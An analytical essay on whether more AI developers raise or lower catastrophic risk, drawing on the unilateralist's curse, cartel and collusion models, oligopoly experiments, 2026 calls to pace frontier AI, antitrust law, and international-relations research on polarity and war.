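For the curse, N should count every developer that can reach a given level of danger, whether or not it is still at the frontier. Counting developers above a fixed compute threshold approximates this better than using a moving threshold, and the number grows as training gets cheaper.

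### Remedies for the curse, and objections to them

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can resolve disagreements that arise because agents know different things, but the evidence may be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree afterwards.

An agent can also correct for the curse on its own, by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. Its decision matters only when everyone else has decided against the step, and then it has probably overestimated the value. If true values are spread around zero about as widely as the errors, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 with two agents and above 1 with four. With V at −1, four agents who follow this rule take the harmful step 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%. But they also miss some good opportunities. A step with a true value of 0.5 would go ahead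 77% of the time instead of 99%.

Developers can instead defer to a law, a vote or a single person. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly approve publication only 3.1% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines. But a vote can't stop a developer that ignores the result. National laws don't solve the problem either if they differ between countries, because the most permissive country then decides.

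The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back. It concludes that calls for caution should rest on specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse can be real even if it has usefully offset too much conformity in the past.

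In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often limit the damage. For example, a researcher can safely be too optimistic about a new drug because later trials can catch the mistake. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. This distinction answers much of the objection from history, because history is a poor guide to steps whose mistakes nobody could correct.

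The model may also portray AI developers too favorably. It assumes they care only about the common good, but a developer that gains customers or prestige from a release has a reason to go ahead even if it thinks the release is slightly harmful.

### When p depends on N

If p changes with the number of developers, we can't tell from the formula alone whether an extra developer raises or lowers the risk. Going from five developers to ten raises the total risk from 9.6% to 18.3% only if p stays at 2%. If competition leads developers to cut precautions, as in most of the race models, p might rise to 3%, and the total would be 26.3%. If the ten developers split the same amount of dangerous work, p might fall to 1%, and the total would still be 9.6%.

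If agents are aware of the curse, a larger N can make the harmful step less likely rather than more. With V at −1, agents who follow the best rule take the harmful step 15.9% of the time if there is one agent, 12.0% if there are two and 8.8% if there are four, because each is more cautious when there are more of them.

A newcomer's p may also be very different from everyone else's. Suppose five careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless sixth has a 10% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 14.4%. Closing the careless developer would reduce it to 4.9%, while closing all five careful ones would reduce it only to 10%.

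## Agreeing to slow down, with few developers or many

If developers would all be safer going slowly, they could agree to do so. Whether they can reach and keep such an agreement depends partly on how many there are.

A larger group of developers is more likely to include one that refuses to slow down. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all of them agree 81% of the time when there are two, 59% when there are five and 35% when there are ten. There are also more disputes to settle between pairs of developers. N developers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three developers have 3 pairs, five have 10 and ten have 45. The difficulty of reaching an agreement grows more slowly than the number of pairs, though, because everyone can sign one text and a single inspector can visit each developer in turn.

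### The smallest group that gains

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of how group size affects cooperation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When members of a group benefit from something whether or not they contribute, each would prefer that the others provide it. In a small group, one member may gain so much that it provides the benefit alone. In a large group, each member usually gets a smaller share of the benefit, organising is harder, and few people notice if someone contributes nothing.

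Part of this doesn't carry over to AI. A lower risk of catastrophe is worth as much to each of ten developers as to each of two, because one developer's survival doesn't reduce another's chance of surviving. But if ten equal developers each cause a tenth of the danger, one that slows down alone makes itself only a little safer and bears the entire loss of customers.

An agreement to slow down may not need every developer to join. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain by cooperating when no one else did. The political scientist Duncan Snidal later used the idea to argue that a few states could maintain international cooperation without one dominant power.

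Suppose that a developer loses 3 by slowing down, but reduces the danger by an amount worth 1 to every developer, including itself. A developer that slows down alone has a net loss of 2. If three slow down together, they break even, and if four do, each gains 1. The smallest group that gains is therefore four, whether there are five developers in the world or ten.

A fifth developer would rather stay out of the pact and get 4 without slowing down than join and get 2. The four members have a reason to stay if the pact would collapse when any one of them left, because each would then get 0 instead of 1. Pacts like this tend to have free riders but can survive them. They are also easier to start than pacts that need all five developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, at least four agree 92% of the time.

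This assumes that outsiders carry on as before. Four may be too few if outsiders speed up to win the customers the four give up, or if one outsider is careless enough to cause a catastrophe by itself.

### Patience, detection and a final prize

Economists who study cartels have worked out how patient the members need to be for a cartel to hold. Suppose N equal sellers all charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit M, so each earns M/N per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns M, but only for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

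Let δ be a seller's patience, meaning how much a dollar in the next round is worth to it today. Keeping to the pact is worth M/N + δM/N + δ²M/N and so on, which adds up to M/[N(1 − δ)]. Cheating is worth M. The pact therefore holds if M/[N(1 − δ)] is at least M, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

In a standard model of price-fixing, two sellers can keep prices high if each values next period's profit at least 0.5 times as much as this period's. With five sellers, the threshold rises to 0.8, because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and can take more from the others by undercutting them.

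The formula assumes that everyone sees the cheating after one round. If detection takes L rounds, the cheater earns M in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/N. In the last column below, a round is one month and patience (δ) is 0.97, so a dollar received a year from now is worth about 69 cents today.

| Sellers | Patience needed if detection takes one round | Longest delay in detection that the pact survives |
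|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 7 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3 months |

A secret training run could easily last three months, so with ten developers even fairly patient ones would need inspectors.

All of this depends on a later round in which to punish a cheater. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can be punished for cheating in it. Sellers will then cheat in the last round whatever happened before, so they can't deter cheating in the round before it either, and by the same reasoning the pact fails in every earlier round. If the end could come at any time, the pact can survive, but each seller has to multiply its patience by the chance that the game continues. With a 20% chance each month that somebody wins for good, a patience of 0.97 falls to about 0.78, which is enough to sustain a pact among four sellers but not five.

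A pact is harder to keep if cheating itself wins the final prize, as a sprint to superintelligence might, because nobody can then punish the winner. Only the danger of the sprint can deter it. Suppose each of N developers has an equal chance of the prize under a safe pact, a cheater wins the prize unless its AI causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is no worse for a developer than losing. Developers then gain by cheating unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 − 1/N, the same formula as before. That is 50% with two developers and 80% with five. If each developer considers a catastrophe as bad as the prize is good, the thresholds fall to 25% and 40%. More developers still make the pact harder to keep, but fear of catastrophe can deter some of the cheating that punishment would deter in a cartel.

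### Collusion in laboratory markets

Economists have tested the effect of group size by having volunteers run imaginary firms. The usual design is a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a perfect cartel produces half as much as fully competitive firms would. In the Nash equilibrium, N firms together produce N/(N + 1) of the competitive output, which is 67% for two firms and 80% for four. Total output therefore shows how well the players have restrained themselves for their common benefit.

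Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs sometimes colluded, while groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output. Groups of four or five never colluded. They usually produced that amount or more, and a few came close to full competition.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds to test whether larger groups only need more time to learn to trust each other. Pairs gradually became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and their average output stayed above the Nash equilibrium level. It had been less clear whether three firms differ from four. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments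 on 368 people and found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

The players in those markets couldn't talk. When Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) let groups of two, four and six firms exchange written messages, the number of firms no longer had a significant effect, even though the players' promises weren't binding. Talking helped larger groups more, because pairs already did fairly well without it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), firms competed on price instead of quantity. Talking also raised profits at every group size in that experiment, but it helped medium-sized groups most.

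These results are some of the best evidence that N matters for restraint, and they also suggest the effect depends largely on communication. They apply only loosely to AI, because the stakes in a laboratory are small and a firm that cheats endangers nobody. Who the players are may also matter. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one earlier study found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference wasn't significant among managers.

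### How far apart the rivals are

Unlike the firms in most of these experiments, AI developers are not equals. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race between two states that build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause failures that hurt both states. The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

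In Stafford and Trager's main example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The effect appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, and if they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race. High stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal failed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

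Paying the laggard in cash not to race can fail where sharing technology works. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps pulling ahead until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then, and a leader that expects this may never pay. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

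In one extension of the model, such a deal can hold even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, for instance if transformative AI is probably many periods away. Secret research then gains the laggard too little to justify its cost and the chance that a failure exposes it.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and got help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is uncertain how much the treaty's bargain contributed to this. Stafford and Trager note that alliances also protected many of these countries, and that some studies find that civilian help makes a weapons programme *more* likely.

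The model has only two players, although the treaty has many members. If several laggards trail the leader by different distances, a deal that suits one might offer too little to a closer rival and more than the leader would give to a more distant one. Having more developers could therefore make this kind of bargain harder to reach, even if every pair could reach one on its own.

### The calls for slower development in 2026

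In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked for the means to make a pact possible, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. This makes sense if the main obstacle to a pact is that no developer can check on the others.

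Amodei went further in his September essay. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits, which could cover training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.
- Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits that they can verify.

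Only the first step is possible for a company on its own, and Anthropic committed to it at once.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind soon backed the essay, but they supported different things. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis connected the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that none of them named a rate of progress, so their support required no sacrifice.

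That criticism of the endorsements is fair, though admitting evaluators has a drawback. Evaluators could also help with the problem in the table above by shortening the time that cheating goes unnoticed. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

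On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation instead of a pact. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a full pause. Within one country, a law binds even the companies that would refuse to join a pact.

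Anthropic also acted alone in delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this period is only 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. Collective-action theory predicts such a difference, because a company falls behind its rivals if it waits alone but not if they wait too. The difference may also have other causes, such as the extra time an outside agency would need to examine a model.

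### Who was missing

The four companies whose leaders supported pacing in September were among the five developers known to use the most AI computing at the end of 2025. The other was Meta. Some of Meta's employees signed the July statement, but Sharma doesn't list its chief executive among Amodei's supporters. The New Indian Express reports, without giving a source, that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. If this is true, SpaceXAI helped block a means of pacing a month before its leader endorsed pacing.

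No Chinese developer was among them either. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a lead of that size would disappear in 12 to 24 months. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

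If a few American companies agreed to slow down, the speed at which Chinese developers caught up would depend on how the Chinese developers make progress. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, they would slow down too, even without signing the pact. If they can advance on their own, the smallest group of developers that gains from a pact probably has to include some of them.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed willing at first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had asked the United States to slow down and to extend its lead over China through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In Stafford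 and Trager's model, a larger lead can persuade a laggard to accept a deal, but it can also remove the leader's reason to offer one. Sharing technology is also what keeps the parties in the pact in their model, and Amodei suggested nearly the opposite.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if China agreed to slow down. Amodei compared a limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can see from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert raises a more basic objection, that nobody can measure the frontier. A limit on training compute would be easier to check than a limit on progress, though developers could partly get around it with better methods.

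### Regulatory capture and competition law

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules protect them, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation. Amodei had proposed that governments require every frontier company to admit evaluators, as Anthropic was doing. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, because a burden a company has already accepted becomes an advantage once its competitors must bear it too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, so new ones would never get started.

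The charge is plausible as a prediction of who would benefit, whatever Amodei's motives are. That benefit is also hard to separate from the aim of making a pact work, because anything that keeps new developers out makes it easier for the rest to agree and to watch one another. The New Indian Express objects that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them. The danger of capture bears more on who should write and enforce the rules than on whether to have any. Karpf (2026), for example, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

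Competition law exists to prevent much of what an agreement to slow down would require. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, without weighing any benefits, and that they could treat a joint slowdown the same way. If they did, a safety rationale probably wouldn't make the agreement legal. If the agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

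Companies have little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are lawful. The US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and according to the blog post *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, it had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. European law raises similar problems. Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful in Europe if they don't stop other firms from entering the market or expanding.

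Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The laboratory experiments offer some support to both sides. Players in larger groups showed little restraint when they could not communicate but managed it once they could, so a ban on talking should hurt a pacing pact more with five developers than with two. But those players used communication to raise prices, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

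Holland & Knight distinguish a promise to slow down together from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much safer legally, but it leaves every developer free to go as fast as before.

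## The number of great powers and war

When states race each other, the worst outcome may be a war. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether war is more likely with two great powers or with several. Both sides accept that a state can watch one rival more closely than it can watch five, but they disagree about whether this keeps the peace.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two great powers towards many. Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that two powers were safer, and he later included the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

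Deutsch and Singer defined a stable system as one in which large-scale war does not break out, most members survive, and none becomes dominant. A system with frequent small wars can be stable in this sense, so the number of wars and their size need separate treatment. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing them up.

### Divided attention and cross-cutting ties

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of powers. Extra pairs can make a pact harder to negotiate, but Deutsch and Singer thought they also give a state a reason not to push any quarrel too far. If there are only two powers, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With more pairs, a state's opponent on one issue can be its ally on the next.

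Their other argument is that each of N powers has N − 1 rivals to watch, so each rival gets an average of 1/(N − 1) of that power's attention.

| Powers | Pairs | Average share of attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 7 | 21 | 17% |
| 10 | 45 | 11% |

Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a state has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before a quarrel can escalate into armed conflict. If the minimum were 20%, for example, a state in a system of seven powers that divided its attention equally among its six rivals would give none of them enough for a quarrel to escalate. The weak point is the assumption of equal attention, since a state with six rivals can still spend half its attention on the one across its border.

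Divided attention should also slow an arms race between two particular states, but not one that every state has joined. In the model that Deutsch and Singer used, from the mathematician Lewis Richardson, each state arms in response to the other's weapons, and the responses can spiral. Suppose one state adds 100 units of weapons. If it has a single rival, all 100 threaten that rival. If it has four, and its weapons are spread evenly among them, each faces only 25 more units and has less reason to respond. But if all five states add 100 units at once, each faces four increases of 25, which is 100 again.

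Deutsch and Singer expected even a multipolar system to destroy itself in the long run, as states disappeared. They cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still considered a system of two tight blocs much less stable, over both short and long periods. They hoped that a move towards more powers in the 1960s would allow time to find a better basis for world order. They noted in a footnote that the argument left out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons.

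### Clear dangers and miscalculation

Waltz argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that because no authority stands above states, each has to provide for its own security. The weapons that make one state feel safe make others feel less safe. War is therefore possible with any number of great powers, but the number affects how well they handle dangerous events.

If there are two great powers, each knows where the danger comes from and that nobody else will deal with it. A loss for one looks like a gain for the other, so both respond quickly. Waltz's example is the invasion of South Korea in 1950. President Truman couldn't dismiss it as a quarrel in a faraway country, as the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had done with Czechoslovakia in 1938, because no other power would have resisted in America's place. Among five powers, it is often unclear who should respond,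 and each can leave the job to another. An ambitious state may then hope that its opponents won't unite, as German leaders did before both world wars.

Waltz (2000) adds that states become less sure of their relative strength as their number grows, and that it is hard to judge how well a coalition will hold together. These judgements are important in a multipolar system because alliances can change the balance of power so much. Brooks (2023) points out in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that gaining or losing one great power as an ally used to affect the balance far more than anything a state could do at home in the short run.

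Allies of roughly equal strength also lose control over their own policy. In 1914, Austria-Hungary was Germany's only reliable major ally on the continent, and Germany couldn't risk losing it, so when Austria-Hungary marched against Serbia, Germany had to follow. In 1956, Britain and France tried to present the United States with a fait accompli by seizing the Suez Canal. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, at little risk to itself, because both allies needed American protection much more than the United States needed them.

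Waltz accepts that two powers overreact to each other, but he considers this less dangerous than miscalculation, the mistake that several powers make. In his view, miscalculation can let events build into a major war, while overreaction leads at most to some unnecessary weapons and perhaps a few limited wars. His preference for two powers depends heavily on that comparison.

The main problem with the argument is that there is little history to test it on. By Waltz's definition, the only bipolar system in modern times began in 1945, the year the United States first used nuclear weapons. He grants that having two powers can't by itself explain why they didn't go to war with each other during the Cold War, and that one of its crises might well have led to war in an earlier age. He also expected the Cold War to last as long as the two-power structure did, but within about two years it was largely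 over, while the Soviet Union still existed.

### One, two, three or something in between

Richard Rosecrance proposed a compromise in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and the Future* (1966). He thought a multipolar world would have more conflicts than a bipolar one, though perhaps less serious ones, and preferred a mixture he called bi-multipolarity. The two strongest states would restrain conflicts among the rest, and the rest would mediate between the two strongest. It isn't obvious that these two roles would work together, because states strong enough to mediate between superpowers may also be strong enough to ignore them.

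Motin argues that a system of three great powers is more dangerous than one with two or many. If he is right, the danger doesn't steadily rise or fall as the number of powers grows. In his account, the two weaker powers usually join against the strongest, and if any power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it can no longer defend. His evidence comes from three ancient systems in the eastern Mediterranean and East Asia. They illustrate how this can happen, but each had three powers, so they can't by themselves show that systems with fewer or more were more peaceful.

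Dale Copeland's *Neorealism and the Myth of Bipolar Stability* (1996) questioned whether a system of two great powers is safe. In his theory, the state most likely to start a major war is a strong one that expects to decline and would rather fight now than later. Suppose such a state has a strength of 100. Against a single rival with a strength of 100, it has a real chance of winning. Among five equal powers, it might have to fight a combined strength of 400, so it would need to be far stronger than any other state before war looked worthwhile. Two powers are therefore dangerous when they are close in strength and one is falling behind. Copeland's examples include Sparta, which feared Athenian growth when it went to war with Athens. Waltz could reply that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack today, but that would again attribute the peace to the weapons rather than to the number of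 powers.

After the Cold War, scholars disagreed about whether having a single dominant power makes war less likely. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for any state to hope to challenge, so states would not fight over who should lead and great powers would compete less over security. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that small states hostile to the dominant power have reason to arm because no other great power can protect them, and that the dominant power has no equal to restrain it from attacking them.

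These two positions are more compatible than they look, because they are about different kinds of war. Wohlforth mostly explains why great powers don't fight one another, and Monteiro explains why the strongest power fights weaker states. A system could have few wars of the first kind and many of the second.

Scholars disagree even about which system exists now. Motin sees three poles. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity", partly because middle powers have made large economic gains. Brooks rejects the idea that multipolarity has returned. Their counts differ because they set different standards for how strong a state must be to qualify as a pole.

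### Power polarity and cluster polarity

Frank Wayman thought Waltz and his opponents were partly talking about different things. His *Bipolarity and War* (1984) separates power polarity, or how capability is spread among states, from cluster polarity, or how states are grouped by friendship and hostility. Each can be bipolar or multipolar, and Europe has had all four combinations. Between the First World War and Hitler's rise, it had several strong states and no fixed camps. During the Second World War, it still had several strong states, but almost all of them belonged to one of two camps. In the early 1950s, it had two dominant powers, each with its own camp. By the early 1970s, the same two powers remained dominant, but their camps had loosened.

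Wayman argues that power bipolarity should make wars smaller, because a dominant state can safely abandon a reckless ally, as the United States did over Suez. Cluster bipolarity should make wars more likely, because it removes the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer valued, as well as neutral states that could mediate or provide a meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. Waltz's view of power could therefore be compatible with Deutsch and Singer's view of camps.

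Cross-cutting ties can also increase tension, because a state that is losing on one issue may inflame another to split its opponents. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which won favour in the Arab world, despite distaste for communism there, by arming states against Israel.

Wayman tested these ideas on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, measuring the system about every five years and the wars in the five years after each measurement. He settled the theory before looking at the data, so he can't have fitted it to the results. He called the system "power bipolar" if the two strongest states held more than half of all the major powers' capabilities, and "power multipolar" if they held less.

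| | Power multipolar | Power bipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 34% | 66% |
| Share of the wars that broke out | 27% | 73% |
| Share of those wars that were large | three-quarters | one-quarter |

Wars broke out about 1.4 times as often per year under power bipolarity as under multipolarity, but the difference isn't statistically significant and could easily be chance. Large wars broke out less than half as often under bipolarity. The multipolar group included both world wars. Wayman reports that the link between bipolarity and fewer large wars weakens, but keeps the same direction, if he changes the cutoff between bipolar and multipolar systems or between large and small wars. Haas (1970) had concluded the reverse, that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Wayman suspected that Haas had classified systems by impression, without separating power from alliances.

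The result supports Waltz less than it seems to. Wayman classifies about two-thirds of the whole period as power bipolar, although the nineteenth century had no bipolar system in Waltz's sense. Wayman's dividing line is easy to pass, because the number of major powers varied between four and eight, and when there are only four, the two strongest always hold at least half of the group's power. The finding is therefore better evidence about the concentration of power than about having exactly two poles.

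Wayman measured cluster polarity by counting each set of major powers that had all promised to defend one another as a single pole, then dividing the number of poles by the number of major powers. If five powers form one alliance of three and one of two, there are two poles and the index is 0.4. If none of the five has an ally, the index is 1. The index was lowest, meaning that the powers were most tightly grouped into alliances, just before the First World War and during the Cold War.

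In the twentieth century, looser camps were associated with less war. The correlation between a five-year rise in the index and the amount of war in the next five years was −0.48. Wayman found a statistically significant correlation of −0.56 between the change in the index and the change in war. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 23% and 31% of the variation. Both correlations are based on only about a dozen readings and partly reflect the two world wars.

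In the nineteenth century, the correlation between a rise in the index and later war was +0.31, so looser camps tended to be followed by more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility may have caused both the loosening and the wars. A state that expected trouble could leave its alliance to keep its options open, and the trouble could then lead to war whether it left or not. This is plausible, but he had no measure of hostility to test it. The same doubt applies to the twentieth century, when governments may have tightened their alliances because they already expected to fight.

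The most useful result for anyone counting actors may be that the spread of power among states had almost no relation to whether they formed rival camps. Over the whole period, the correlation between the alliance index and the share of power held by the two strongest states was 0.01.

### An index of concentration

Before Wayman, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey had measured how unequal the major powers were, in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). They combined population, industry and military strength into one share for each state, although Waltz held that a state's capabilities can't be weighed separately like this. If sᵢ is a state's share and N is the number of major powers, their concentration index is

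CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

The sum of squared shares, Σsᵢ², is also used to calculate the effective number of developers. It ranges from 1/N, when all states have equal shares, to 1, when one state has everything. Subtracting 1/N and dividing by 1 − 1/N rescales this range so that CON always runs from 0 to 1.

CON therefore measures inequality but not the number of powers. Two states with shares of 60% and 40% have a CON of 0.2, and so do five states if one has 36% and the others have 16% each. The effective number is about 1.9 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so anyone studying the number of powers would want both CON and the effective number.

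Epoch AI estimated the computing of five AI developers for December 2025. Their CON is about 0.17, which means the computing was divided fairly equally. Yet the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had 54% of the total, just enough to make the group bipolar by Wayman's rule. This again suggests that the rule's threshold is low, since the other three are not minor developers.

Singer and his colleagues found that when capabilities were more concentrated, the major powers fought less in the twentieth century but more in the nineteenth. Wayman later found a similar reversal between the centuries for alliances. Almost forty years after Singer's study, Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, were still examining whether CON, the index of concentration, has any connection with conflict.

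The results may be mixed partly because the relationship isn't a straight line. *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found that war was most frequent when capabilities were moderately concentrated among the major powers, and less frequent at both extremes. It also separated concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. If the finding is right, making a fairly equal system more concentrated would first raise the frequency of war and then lower it. Studies that covered different ranges of concentration could therefore reach opposite results.

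### When the number itself predicts little

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the economist of the same surname behind the AGI race model) counted poles across all states instead of only the major powers. According to Wayman, he then calculated the number of pairs of poles and found that more pairs went with more war in the next five years, the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer expected. The correlation was 0.32, so the number of pairs accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the amount of war.

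Wayman's objection is a good reason to be cautious about counts in general. In 1960, this method counted a cluster of Finland and Mongolia as a pole. That cluster raised the number of poles from 10 to 11, and so the number of pairs of poles from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. This method ranks the 1950s among the most multipolar decades, while Wayman's ranks them as the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars. Each method is defensible for some purpose, but Finland and Mongolia probably had little effect on whether the superpowers fought.

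Bueno de Mesquita also measured the tightness of each pole, meaning how closely the members of a bloc shared the same alliances. *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1975) found no relation between tightness itself and the amount of war major powers began. *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1978) found no support for the usual theories linking the number of poles to war, but it found that *increases* in tightness were closely linked to the occurrence and length of wars in the twentieth century.

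Earlier writers assumed that leaders react to uncertainty in some typical way. On that assumption, a complicated system of many powers should be peaceful if uncertainty makes leaders cautious and violent if it makes them gamble. Bueno de Mesquita assumes instead that uncertainty comes from changes in the structure of the system. Leaders who have dealt with the same five powers for decades may understand them well, while leaders in a two-power system can be badly confused if one power is rising fast.

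Although Wayman and Bueno de Mesquita disagree about almost everything else, both find that camps tightened before war in the twentieth century. Neither can rule out that the camps tightened because states expected war. Still, the evidence linking war to tightening camps is better than the evidence linking it to any particular number of powers.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

People have also argued about how many countries should have nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability*, a 1966 article in World Politics, described two schools of thought that gave opposite answers. Traditional balance-of-power theorists favoured several powers over two, while arms-control theorists saw every additional nuclear power as a direct threat to stability.

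Waltz preferred two great powers to several, but he argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states could make war less likely. These views are consistent because a state can have nuclear weapons without being a great power. A great power must be strong enough to shape the whole system, while a nuclear state only needs to be able to hurt an attacker unbearably, which a fairly weak state can do.

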